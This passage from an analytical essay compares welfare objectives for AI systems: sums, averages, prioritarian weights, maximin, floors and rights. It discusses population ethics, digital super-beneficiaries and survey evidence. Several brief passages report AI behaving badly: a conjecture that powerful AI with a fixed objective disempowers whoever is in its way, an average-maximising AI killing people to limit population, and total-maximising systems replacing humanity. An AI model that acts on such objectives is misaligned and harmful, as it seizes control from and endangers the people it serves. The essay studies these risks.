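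Some philosophers accept it, partly because the alternatives also have unwelcome results. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems showing this, and Eckersley applies them to AI objectives. One shows that four reasonable requirements contradict each other. In the numbers below, 80 is an excellent life and anything from 1 to 3 is barely worth living.

1. Making existing people better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse. So 10 people at 81 together with 990 people at 1 are at least as good as 10 people at 80.
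2. If enough people are at the bottom, raising them at the expense of the few at the top is at least as good. So 1,000 people at 2 are at least as good as 10 at 81 and 990 at 1.
3. If two equal populations have the same size, the one with higher wellbeing is better. So 1,000 people at 3 are better than 1,000 at 2.
4. Some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose 10 people at 80 are such a population. They are then at least as good as 1,000 at 3.

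The first three requirements together imply that 1,000 people at 3 is better than 10 people at 80, which contradicts the fourth. A plain sum meets the first three but fails the fourth. Caring about equality for its own sake doesn't resolve the contradiction, because a preference for equality supports the second step.

Developers can't avoid the problem by having a system learn from people's judgements, because any complete ranking it learns must still break one of the requirements. Eckersley recommends giving high-stakes systems an uncertain objective, for instance one that assigns a probability to each outcome being better than another. He proves that with a four-step cycle like this one, some requirement will have at least a 25 per cent chance of being broken. The system could then ask people what to do in doubtful cases, but it would make no firm recommendation on many choices that affect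 who exists.

He also conjectures, without offering proof, that a powerful system with a fully certain, open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower anyone who might get in its way, while one with an uncertain objective generally won't.

### Three objectives for a powerful AI

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask what a transformative AI, one that does every economically valuable task better than humans, would do if it had taken over society's main decisions and could redistribute consumption and control population size. In the table, N is the number of people, C is their total consumption, c is one person's consumption, and u is a function that gives the wellbeing from a given level of consumption.

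| Objective | Score at each moment | Population | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × u(C) | As many people as possible, with lives barely worth living | No reason to redistribute |
| Average | u(C) | Few people | No reason to redistribute |
| Worst-off person | u(lowest c) | No direct preference | From rich to poor until everyone consumes the same |

The full objectives add these scores up over time, give less weight to later years and multiply each score by the probability that humanity has survived. Growiec and Prettner warn that an AI maximising the average might use "anything from birth control policies to outright killing" to limit the population. The worst-off objective has a similar problem, because the lowest level also rises if the worst-off person disappears.

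The redistribution column seems to count against Hendrycks's claim only because the formulas apply u to the whole society's consumption, so a dollar adds the same amount whoever spends it. If they applied u to each person's consumption and then averaged the results, equal shares would rank first in any fixed group of similar people. The population column doesn't depend on this choice. With 90 units and u applied to each person separately, the total is highest with 33 people, and the average is highest with one person who has everything.

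The shape of the curve also affects how much extinction risk a system would accept. When η is above 1, which means wellbeing has an upper limit, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner would give up a great deal to avoid extinction and might refuse to develop transformative AI at all. When η is 1 or less, the benefits of explosive growth can outweigh the risk. They caution that people's willingness to shift spending between years may be weak evidence of how much extinction risk humanity should accept. A system that applied an η estimated for tax policy to this decision could risk everyone's lives on the basis of household savings data.

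### Utility monsters and digital minds

Parfit thought it hard to imagine a single being like Nozick's utility monster, with a life millions of times better than the best human one, but easy to imagine millions of extra lives. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that digital minds, meaning AI systems with wellbeing of their own, could far exceed humans in both ways. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and give nine reasons why digital minds might qualify. These are the easiest to picture:

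- Digital minds may be cheap to keep. They don't need food, housing or transport. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life.
- They may run fast. A mind that thinks thousands of times faster than a human could fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.
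- They may feel more pleasure. Boredom and tolerance limit human enjoyment. Evolution may also have made pain more intense than pleasure, since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much. Designers could remove these limits.
- They may be easy to satisfy. If wellbeing consists of satisfied preferences, a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist already has all it wants.
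- Anyone with enough hardware can copy them.

Shulman and Bostrom's argument about the size of minds also applies to animals. If wellbeing grows more slowly than the resources minds need as they get larger, the most efficient minds are tiny, and insects may already have a greater combined capacity for wellbeing than humans. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would be best. Humans would be best only if efficiency peaked near human size, which Shulman and Bostrom consider a suspicious coincidence. When wellbeing is simply added up, numbers can make up for almost any difference in capacity. If one kind of animal outnumbered people by a billion to one, each animal would need only a billionth of a person's wellbeing for the two groups to count equally.

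The commentary *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate individual and group gains. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual that gains more than a human, but their first reason, rapid copying, shows only that a large group could gain more. The distinction matters to anyone who thinks that a strong claim can outweigh any number of weak ones, but not to a system that maximises total wellbeing, because it only adds up the gains.

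For such a system, copying is a greater threat to humans than a single utility monster, because diminishing returns limit how much one being receives. On the logarithmic curve, a being with 99 times a person's conversion rate gets 99 per cent of what the two share, and the person keeps 1 per cent. But if the system can always spend the next unit of resources on another copy, returns don't diminish. A human life on the same curve produces at most 0.37 of wellbeing per unit of resources, when it receives 2.72 units. If digital minds produce more than that per unit, the total is higher with no humans at all. Shulman and Bostrom similarly conclude that simple utilitarianism would transfer everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful.

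Less extreme principles can also leave humans with very little. Suppose a government pays everyone, including digital minds, the same basic income. As the digital minds multiply, the payment falls below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead aims for equal benefits, or sends money where it does the most good, digital minds still have a strong claim to the money, because the same amount might extend a human's life by a day or a digital mind's by a year.

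### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest it could also be over 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds might make the world astronomically rich.

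With 0.01 per cent of the world's resources, people could get 90 per cent of the wellbeing that all of those resources would give them, but only if the world were rich enough. How rich depends heavily on η. On the logarithmic curve, with wellbeing counted from the neutral level, the world's resources would have to be 10^40 times the neutral amount for each person. At η = 1.61, about 430,000 times would be enough. Nobody has measured η anywhere near these levels of wealth. Even so, 0.01 per cent of a rich enough world would give everyone a far better income than most people have now.

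A system that maximises the total would not choose this compromise, because it would still gain by taking the last 0.01 per cent. The case for the compromise rests on moral uncertainty, respect for different moral views and the wish to avoid conflict.

This arrangement would also be hard to maintain, because humans would be a tiny minority and digital minds with equal voting rights could vote to end it. Shulman and Bostrom consider limits on copying, shared votes for copies and designing most digital minds to support the arrangement. They point out that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes, governments would probably restrict human reproduction too. They are less sure that it is right to engineer minds to consent to a particular distribution or to protecting it.

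### Hendrycks's case against utilitarianism

Hendrycks's textbook suggested that maximising wellbeing might reduce inequality, while his essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that utilitarianism at AI companies endangers humanity. The two positions are compatible because the textbook discusses people sharing resources, whereas the essay discusses AI systems that might benefit from resources more than people do. The reasoning that favours moving a dollar from a billionaire to a poor person, who gains more from it, would also favour moving it from the poor person to an AI that gained even more.

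The essay is largely right as a criticism of the theory. If AI systems can have wellbeing and produce more of it than people from the same resources, and only the total matters, then replacing people can be the best outcome. Shulman and Bostrom had already accepted that this follows. Hendrycks adds that reserving a small share of resources for humans may not be possible in practice, because nobody will control events that precisely. People might have to choose between securing human survival and keeping open the chance of much greater total wellbeing.

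The essay's claims about the views of people in AI have weaker support. It says that a large fraction of AI developers hold or lean towards utilitarian views, but it cites no survey. It also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. He estimates that about 5 per cent accept it because AI would be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and someone who expects AI to be morally superior need not be a total utilitarian.

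Hendrycks also lists marriages, a shared house and other ties between AI company staff and effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Such ties don't show what anyone would do if human survival were at stake. He accepts that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction, but predicts that utilitarians would be unlikely to side with humanity if forced to choose. Whether or not he is right, a system that maximised total wellbeing could have a reason to replace people even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

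Commenters in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* dispute both parts of the essay. One says that effective altruists worry about extinction almost obsessively, and that a utilitarian may want humans to stay in control because AI systems might have no wellbeing, or might suffer. The same commenter objects that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because its conclusion is unwelcome, though its conclusion would have been unwelcome to slave owners too. This comparison is a fair reply to an argument from popularity, but it doesn't show that humans should accept being replaced. Another commenter points out that a misaligned AI would pursue its own arbitrary goals instead of anyone's wellbeing, so a utilitarian who welcomed happy successors would still have to solve alignment first.

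The thread also contains criticism of Eigenism, the alternative Hendrycks favours, which gives more weight to the wellbeing of those one is more closely connected to. A commenter asks whether this would justify favouring one's own sex or race, and Hendrycks denies this for race. The commenter also reports that a table in the paper on Eigenism gives a family dog about 75 per cent of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. If rich people are mostly connected with other rich people, an AI assistant that adopted its owner's weights would also tend to keep resources where they already are.

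### What the utilitarian answers give up

Doubt about whether machines can feel anything weakens their claim to resources but may not remove it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that digital minds have experiences as valuable as ours, and the same energy sustains 120 times as much digital life as human life. The expected wellbeing is then 1.2 times what humans would get from that energy. A system could treat the chance as zero, but if digital minds did have experiences, it might cause vast suffering without counting any of it. Treating it as zero is also easier to justify for hedonists than for people who think wellbeing consists of satisfied preferences, because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, an AI could have preferences without being conscious.

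A system could divide its confidence between moral theories. Some methods of doing this may still favour spending everything on super-beneficiaries, because a theory the system thinks unlikely can determine the choice if the values it implies are large enough. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that uncertainty would lead the system to set some resources aside for existing humans. That requires a way to compare theories that measure different things. Eckersley shows the problem with combining total and average wellbeing at a fixed exchange rate. If the two count equally for today's population, the total counts a thousand times as much as the average once the population is a thousand times larger.

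Person-affecting views hold that morality requires improving people's lives, but not creating extra people because they would be happy. An AI system that followed this view would have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and would have a duty not to if they would harm people who already exist. However, the strict form of the view gives no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Weaker versions give existing people extra weight but still count everyone else. Some versions also count creating miserable lives as bad without counting creating happy ones as good. None of these versions protects humans for long if someone builds super-beneficiaries anyway, because those digital minds would then exist and have claims of their own.

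Designers could limit the objective to the wellbeing of humans alive today. Hendrycks's original argument about rich and poor would then apply without complications from possible people or machines. But animals, digital minds and future generations would count only as far as they benefited living people, and the system would use up whatever the next generation needs if that raised the total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about goods missing from a measure suggests how badly those left out of the objective could fare. Eckersley warns that a system trained on people's feedback may adopt a similar limit that nobody chose, since only existing people can give feedback.

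Counting all humans, whenever they live, would protect future generations from this. It would also bring back the choice between thirty people at wellbeing level 3 and ten people at level 8.

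## Harm to a few, and objectives that give the worst off more weight

A system that measures everyone's wellbeing perfectly and pursues nothing else could still recommend a policy that ruins one person's life. Suppose everyone in a city has a wellbeing of 60, and a policy would lower one person to 10 while raising a million others by 0.001 each. The gains add up to 1,000 and the loss is 50, so a system that maximises the plain sum adopts the policy. It would do so for any number of beneficiaries above 50,000.

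The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a similar case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, under equipment that has crushed his hand and keeps giving him electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Waiting an hour until the match ends would not make his injury worse, but he would be in great pain the whole time. If each viewer's enjoyment counts for something, a large enough audience outweighs Jones's pain. Scanlon thought we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

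If a system treated a gain of 0.001 points as too small to count, it would presumably ignore equally small losses too. After 1,000 decisions that each lowered everyone's wellbeing by 0.001 points, everyone would have lost a whole point, and the system would have counted none of it as harm.

A better defence of the sum is that people accept small risks of terrible harm for small benefits whenever they drive to a shop. Suppose the policy picked its victim at random. Each person would have about a one-in-a-million chance of losing 50 points and would otherwise gain 0.001. They would gain 0.00095 on average, so anyone who is neutral about risks to their own wellbeing would accept the policy. Jones's case is different because everyone already knows who will suffer, and people disagree about whether that should matter.

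### The separateness of persons

Going to the dentist is sensible because the person who bears the pain also avoids worse pain later. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls objects that utilitarians apply this reasoning to society as if it were one person. He concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons" (quoted in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*). The viewers' enjoyment doesn't compensate Jones for his hour of pain. Nozick argued similarly that using one person for another's benefit fails to respect that he is a separate person.

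The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare replied, in a passage quoted in *sacrifice and separate persons* (2005), that having equal concern for everyone simply means giving equal weight to their interests. Hare is right that the sum is impartial, since Jones's pain counts for as much as the same pain would in anyone else. But impartiality doesn't answer the complaint that nobody has compensated Jones.

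If the objection means that nobody may ever add up benefits to different people, it is hard to explain why a rescuer should save five strangers instead of one. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, rejects the claim that taking the separateness of persons seriously rules out adding up benefits in this way. The objection also applies to rules that give extra weight to the worse off, because they too let many people's gains outweigh one person's loss.

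### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

Bentham and Mill largely took it for granted that the best outcome is the one with the largest total. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His aggregation theorem concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state its premises roughly like this:

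- For each person, the ranking of prospects follows expected utility theory. This means that someone can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that a prospect is better for the person when its average utility, weighted by probability, is higher.
- The overall moral ranking of prospects also follows expected utility theory.
- If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This premise is called ex-ante Pareto.

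The conclusion is that the overall ranking matches a weighted sum of people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why with an example. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether they both get the fruit they like or both get a coconut. In a second lottery, the coin toss decides which of them gets the fruit they like, and the other person gets a coconut. Ann and Bob each have the same chances in both lotteries, so ex-ante Pareto implies that the lotteries are equally good.

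If the outcome in which both get coconuts counts as zero, the lottery in which they win or lose together is worth half as much as pleasing both. The other lottery is worth half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob. Since the lotteries are equally good, pleasing both must be worth as much as pleasing only Ann plus pleasing only Bob.

Someone who values equality for its own sake can object. When Ann and Bob win or lose together, they always end up equal, whereas the other lottery always leaves one worse off than the other. An egalitarian can therefore prefer the first lottery even though each person's chances are the same in both. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that egalitarians of this kind have a principled reason to reject ex-ante Pareto.

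In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection. He objected to applying expected utility theory to the moral ranking because the theory, like the plain sum, gives no value in itself to an equal chance, such as a coin toss between two transplant patients.

### Whether Harsanyi's utilities are wellbeing

Even someone who accepts all the premises can doubt that they support utilitarianism. Harsanyi's utilities come from rankings of risky prospects. If an apple for certain is as good for Ann as an even chance of her best or worst fruit, the apple's utility is halfway between the utilities of those two fruits. It doesn't follow that the wellbeing she gets from the apple is also halfway between. Sen pressed this objection, and the economist John Weymark stated it formally. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) later conceded that he and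 Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had pointed out.

The difference affects which outcomes a system would choose. Suppose utility is the square root of wellbeing. Two people with a wellbeing of 5 each then have a total utility of 4.47, while one person at 10 and another at 0 have 3.16. A system that maximises total utility would choose the equal outcome, although total wellbeing is the same in both. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that if each extra unit of wellbeing adds less utility than the last, Harsanyi's theorem supports a prioritarian rule instead of a utilitarian one.

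On their reading, the theorem links how cautious people should be about their own wellbeing to how much extra weight the worse off should get, though the two questions seem separate. If a gamble with even odds of doubling one's wellbeing or losing it all is just as good as keeping what one has, utility rises in a straight line with wellbeing, and the theorem leads to the plain sum of everyone's wellbeing. Broome calls this risk neutrality Bernoulli's hypothesis and admits that it seems implausible at first.

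Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that wellbeing had a precise scale before anyone used risk to define one. People can agree that one box is bigger than another without agreeing whether "twice the size" refers to height, surface area or volume, a comparison Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow from her. If amounts of wellbeing were equally vague, Harsanyi was free to make them precise by using utilities, and his conclusion is then utilitarian. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend the theorem differently, by assuming that a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk already exists and can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that anyone who obeys the conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum.

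The basic theorem does not require the weights on different people's wellbeing to be equal. To get equal weights, designers need a further premise, for instance that swapping which person has which level of wellbeing never makes an outcome better or worse. Greaves accepts this criticism of Harsanyi too.

Her defence also gives little support to an AI system that adds up survey answers. If amounts of wellbeing have meaning only because of how people should weigh risks, the designers have to measure wellbeing by how people should weigh risks. Adding up life satisfaction scores, or years of healthy life, is then justified only if those numbers increase linearly with Harsanyi's utilities.

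### Giving gains to the worse off more weight

Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, describe prioritarian rules as a family that ranges from almost no extra weight for the worse off to almost absolute priority. Economists often use this version:

W = Σ w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or Σ ln(w) when γ = 1.

Here w is each person's wellbeing, and Σ is the sum over everyone. The formula has the same shape as the curve with η, but it applies to wellbeing instead of money, so its effect adds to that of diminishing returns. It is the plain sum at γ = 0 and approaches maximin as γ grows without limit.

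An extra point of wellbeing for someone at 10 counts 6^γ times as much as one for someone at 60. The table shows how many people would each have to gain 0.001 points to outweigh one person's fall from 60 to 10.

| Rule | Weight of a point at 10 compared with one at 60 | Beneficiaries needed | Are a million enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (γ = 0) | 1 | 50,000 | Yes |
| γ = 1 | 6 | 108,000 | Yes |
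| γ = 2 | 36 | 300,000 | Yes |
| γ = 3 | 216 | 1,050,000 | No, narrowly |
| γ = 4 | 1,296 | 4.3 million | No |
| Maximin | No limit | No number is enough | No |

A system with γ at 3 would reject the policy if it helped a million people but adopt it if it helped two million. A system with γ at 6 would adopt it if it helped 100 million. Extra weight therefore increases the total benefit needed to justify harming someone but does not rule the harm out, and a system that affects enough people can usually produce that benefit.

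The rule makes a larger difference when a few people share resources. Dora and Emil share 90 units, and Emil's conversion rate is half Dora's.

| Rule | Units (Dora, Emil) | Wellbeing (Dora, Emil) | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60, 30 | 8.19, 3.40 | 11.59 |
| γ = 1 | 45, 45 | 7.61, 3.81 | 11.42 |
| γ = 2 | 35, 55 | 7.11, 4.01 | 11.12 |
| Maximin | 9, 81 | 4.39, 4.39 | 8.79 |

With γ at 1, Emil gets half of the units despite his lower conversion rate. Halving all of someone's wellbeing figures lowers the logarithmic score by the same amount whatever they receive, so it doesn't change how the units are divided. Emil would therefore still get 45 units if he gained as much as Dora but the data recorded only half of his gain. With γ at 2, the same error would raise his share to 55 units. Neither value of γ protects against errors that lower all of a person's scores by a fixed amount.

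Applied to Ana, Ben and Cara, the logarithmic rule picks the education programme instead of the park.

An objective that gives modest priority to the worse off can still favour an outcome that leaves them with less. Adler and Norheim retell philosopher Thomas Nagel's case of a parent with a healthy child and a seriously ill one. With Parfit's numbers, moving to the city gives the healthy child a wellbeing of 20 and the ill child 10, while moving to a suburb gives them 25 and 9. The plain sum favours the suburb by 34 to 30, and the logarithmic rule favours it too. The city ranks first only when γ is above about 1.9.

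### What is wrong with maximin

Maximin protects Jones from the viewers. It also implies that raising the worst-off person's wellbeing by 0.1 is better than raising everybody else's from 60 to 90, as long as that person is still the worst off afterwards. Most people who want to protect the worst off don't want to give up that much for them.

If no available policy can help the worst-off person, maximin ranks all policies that leave that person's wellbeing unchanged as equal. A refinement called leximin breaks these ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third-worst-off if those are also tied, and so on. It still gives absolute priority to the worst-off position at which two outcomes differ.

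Maximin also needs the most accurate measurements, because a single score can decide everything. Even without a grouch, random errors are enough to misdirect it. Suppose a million people all have a wellbeing of 60, and a survey measures each of them with a random error whose standard deviation is 5. The lowest score will typically be about 36. A system using maximin would then give its resources to the person whose score was lowered most by error. Prioritarian rules have a milder version of the problem. With γ at 3, a person at 60 whom a survey wrongly places at 10 gets 216 times the weight they should.

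### Choosing γ

Surveys of wellbeing cannot determine the right γ, because γ expresses how much priority the worse off should have. Setting it at zero, which gives them no extra priority, is also a choice. Adler and Norheim see this flexibility as an advantage because policymakers can choose the degree of priority they consider reasonable. But it also lets designers reach the answer they want. In the policy with a million beneficiaries, raising γ from 2.9 to 3 changes the recommendation, and it is hard to imagine an argument that would justify 3 but rule out 2.9.

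The effect of γ also depends on where zero lies on the wellbeing scale. Suppose researchers find that every score should be 10 points higher, so that the policy lowers one person's score from 70 to 20. The loss and the gains are the same size as before, but a system with γ at 3 now adopts the policy, because a fall from 70 to 20 is proportionally smaller than a fall from 60 to 10. The plain sum gives the same answer on both scales as long as the population is fixed.

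If γ is 1 or more, the score falls without limit as someone's wellbeing approaches zero. No number of small gains could then justify lowering a person to zero, although lowering them to 1 could still be acceptable. The formula also stops working for lives below zero, which may be the ones that most need priority. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention 1 − e^(−w) as a rule that works for negative values. Under that rule, priority depends on how many points apart two people are instead of the ratio of their levels, so moving the zero point no longer matters. Designers still have to choose how quickly priority falls as wellbeing rises.

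Prioritarian rules can also override what everyone would choose for themselves. Suppose a programme gives each person an independent, even chance of ending up at 80 or 20, while the alternative guarantees everyone 49. The programme gives each person 50 on average, so people who are neutral about risks to their own wellbeing would all prefer it. A prioritarian system with γ at 1 ranks the programme equal to a guaranteed 40 for everyone, so it would choose the alternative. Its designers can reject the assumption that people should be neutral about such risks, or accept that a policy may be worse overall even though everyone has better prospects under it.

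### Whether equality itself matters

Parfit pointed out that prioritarians don't object to inequality as such. He used the analogy of people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe because the air is thin and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a prioritarian gives extra weight to a person whose wellbeing is 10 because 10 is low, whether or not anyone else is at 60.

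An egalitarian thinks it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Parfit argued that a sensible egalitarian must also care about how well off people are, because otherwise they would have no reason to prefer everyone doing well to everyone doing badly. Adler and Norheim distinguish moderate egalitarians, who always welcome a change that helps some people and harms nobody, from strong egalitarians, who may oppose such a change if it widens the gap. If some people have a wellbeing level of 60 and others 10, and nothing can be done for those at 10, a strong egalitarian might want to make those at 60 worse off. Many people see this as a decisive objection to the strong view.

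The moderate view has a stranger implication, which is that the better of two options can depend on how well off unaffected people are. One moderately egalitarian rule multiplies total wellbeing by one minus the Gini coefficient. Suppose a decision affects Hana and Ivan but not Jo. Option X leaves Hana at 10 and Ivan at 20, while option Y leaves them at 12 and 16. If Jo is at 30, X scores 46.7 and Y scores 46.0, so X is better. If Jo is at 5, X scores 25.0 and Y scores 25.7, so Y is better. An egalitarian can accept this, because Jo's level affects how unequal the society is. But an AI system using such a rule would need to know how well off everybody is before choosing between two treatments for one patient. With the plain sum or a prioritarian rule, it could ignore anyone the choice doesn't affect.

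People's preferences about equality could also affect the plain sum of wellbeing. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, argues that economists too often assume people care only about themselves, when many have preferences about how resources are distributed. If satisfying a preference for equality adds to people's wellbeing, a utilitarian system has a reason to reduce inequality even when doing so leaves somewhat fewer resources overall. Manski recognises that some people want more inequality, or want to discriminate against certain groups, and a sum that counted all preferences would count theirs too.

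### Floors and rights

Designers could protect people by ruling out some options and letting the system maximise total wellbeing among the rest. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, propose building AI systems that maximise a social welfare function subject to constraints such as a budget. In their example of a bank, a machine-learning model predicts which applicants would repay a loan, and a separate optimisation step sets how much to lend to each. Designers could add a floor on wellbeing as another constraint in that step.

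A floor of 20 would block the policy that lowers one person to 10, no matter how many others gain. Chen and Hooker also describe training a model on a score that combines accuracy and welfare. If designers added the floor to such a score as a penalty, large enough gains elsewhere could outweigh it, so it would no longer be a firm limit.

A floor on each person's wellbeing can reverse who gets more resources when the system maximises the total. If both Dora and Emil must have a wellbeing of at least 4, Emil gets about 55 of the 90 units instead of 30, and the total falls only from 11.59 to 11.13. But the system gives Emil just enough to reach the floor, because any further unit would add more to the total if it went to Dora. No division can meet a floor of 4.5, so the designers would need another rule, and telling the system to get as close to the floor as possible would bring back maximin.

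A floor also doesn't protect people from large losses that leave them just above it. With a floor of 20, a system could lower someone from 60 to 21 to give enough other people 0.001 each. Almost every large policy has some chance of pushing somebody below the floor, so a strict ban on doing so would rule out almost all of them. Allowing each person a one-in-a-million risk would permit a policy expected to push about 300 people below the floor in a country of 300 million.

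Rights work differently from floors because they restrict what a system may do to someone, whatever that person's level of wellbeing. A right not to be tortured protects people with a wellbeing of 90 as much as people at 20. It does not help someone who is at 10 because of an illness, whereas a floor would require the system to help if it could. Some rights protect inequality. A system that had to respect an unlimited right to keep one's earnings could not tax the rich to help the poor.

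Designers also have to decide whether a principle is an absolute limit or one consideration among others. Manski cites the economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz, who distinguished three ways economists see the principle of treating similar people alike. It can be something that maximising welfare usually recommends anyway, a separate value to weigh against welfare, or a restriction on which policies a government may use. Only the third would reliably rule out a tax on height. Adler and Norheim suggest that people who believe in such restrictions can still use a prioritarian rule to evaluate outcomes.

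### What people choose

Harsanyi and Rawls asked what people would choose if they didn't know which position in society they would have. Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that a rational person would choose the highest average utility. Rawls called this situation the veil of ignorance and argued for protecting the worst-off position. Researchers have since asked ordinary people versions of this question.

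In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues report five studies with 2,508 participants. The participants joined a group whose members harvested trees, some in dense fields and others in sparse ones. They chose a principle for the group's AI assistant, which could either raise the total harvest, mainly by helping in the dense fields, or give priority to the worst-off members. Only some participants knew which kind of field they would have.

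Participants who didn't know their position chose to help the worst off more often than those who did. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to stick with it after learning their position. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained the result.

These people were dividing help with a harvest, which is a resource, so diminishing returns alone could lead someone to help the worst off. The choice can therefore reflect η as well as γ, and the study doesn't show that they reject maximising total wellbeing.

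In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues had an AI system design a rule for redistribution. People played an online investment game in groups of four, often with one player starting richer than the other three. They could keep their money or put it into a shared fund, which grew before a payout rule divided it among them. The researchers trained simulated players to behave like the human ones, then used reinforcement learning to find the payout rule that would win the most votes.

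When real players voted, a majority preferred the AI system's rule to alternatives that people had designed. The rule reduced the initial inequality by rewarding players for the share of their own money that they contributed, and it paid very little to those who contributed only a small share. The players therefore seem to have wanted redistribution combined with a penalty for free-riding, which neither a plain sum nor maximin includes for its own sake. But a rule needs only a majority to win. The other three players could outvote the richest, and in a group with one poor player and three rich ones, the same objective might have produced a rule that favoured the rich.

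Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, avoided the confusion between resources and wellbeing by asking directly about life satisfaction. They recruited 300 people in the UK, with quotas for age, sex and party, and analysed 297 responses. The participants read descriptions of five lives, which they typically rated at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10. They then made two kinds of choice:

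- In a medical decision about their own life, they chose between a certain outcome and a gamble that could leave them better or worse off.
- As a policymaker, they chose between the same life for everyone and a policy that made some people better off and others worse off. The policy would affect them too, but they didn't know how.

The chance of the worse outcome started at one in two and fell step by step, to as low as one in a million, until the participant accepted the gamble. When choices involving death were excluded, 79 per cent of participants were averse to risk in their own lives and 87 per cent were averse to inequality in society. Their answers were not significantly related to their political views.

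Participants chose between everyone living at a satisfaction of 6 and a policy that would put most people at 8 and the rest at 4. The typical participant refused the policy when one person in five would end up at 4, even though average satisfaction would have been 7.2, and accepted it when only one in ten would. If satisfaction scores were exact measures of wellbeing, these choices would imply a γ of roughly 4 to 6, high enough to rule out the policy that lowers one person to 10 for a million tiny gains. But if going from 4 to 6 is a bigger improvement than going from 6 to 8, a lower γ would explain the same choices. Participants may also have worried about ending up at 4 themselves.

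Cooper and colleagues applied the participants' answers to the UK, where average life satisfaction was 7.45. Depending on how they combined the policymaker answers, giving everyone a score of 6.53 or 5.69 would be as good as the actual distribution. These figures depend on how people understand small probabilities, which they tend to overestimate. When the researchers corrected for this, the actual average was 0.30 to 0.74 points above the equivalent equal score, across measures based on both kinds of choice.

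The participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. On a measure where 1 is neutral, the typical figures were 4.0 for inequality and 2.2 for risk. By Harsanyi's reasoning, their attitude to both should be the same. The participants may have believed, on reflection, that people should take fewer chances with others' lives than with their own. The study's design might also explain the difference, since the personal choices came first and had a medical setting.

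Designers can use evidence of this kind to learn which rules people would accept, which matters for a system that governs them, but it can't show that a rule is right. Even if most of a television audience voted to leave Jones where he is until the match ends, Scanlon's argument would be just as strong. The people with most at stake may also be missing from the vote, as children and people too ill to take part usually are. Cooper and colleagues, whose results could serve as a ready-made welfare function for an AI system, say that human rights hold regardless of any such calculation. They recommend that, at least for now, no system relying on their figures operate without human supervision.

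## How language models allot resources and weigh people

Nobody has yet built an AI system that divides real resources with the goal of maximising total wellbeing. Language models are the closest systems in wide use, because developers train them on people's preferences, a rough proxy for wellbeing. Researchers have begun to test how these models divide work, goods and money.

### One reward model for many people

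In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. They normally fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons of answers. When people want different things, the highest-scoring answer may not be the one that gives them the most total wellbeing.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyse this loss. They assume that a person usually chooses the answer that is better for them, and does so more reliably the bigger the difference:

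probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (wellbeing from x − wellbeing from y))).

If β is 0, every choice is a coin toss. The higher β is, the more closely people's choices follow their wellbeing.

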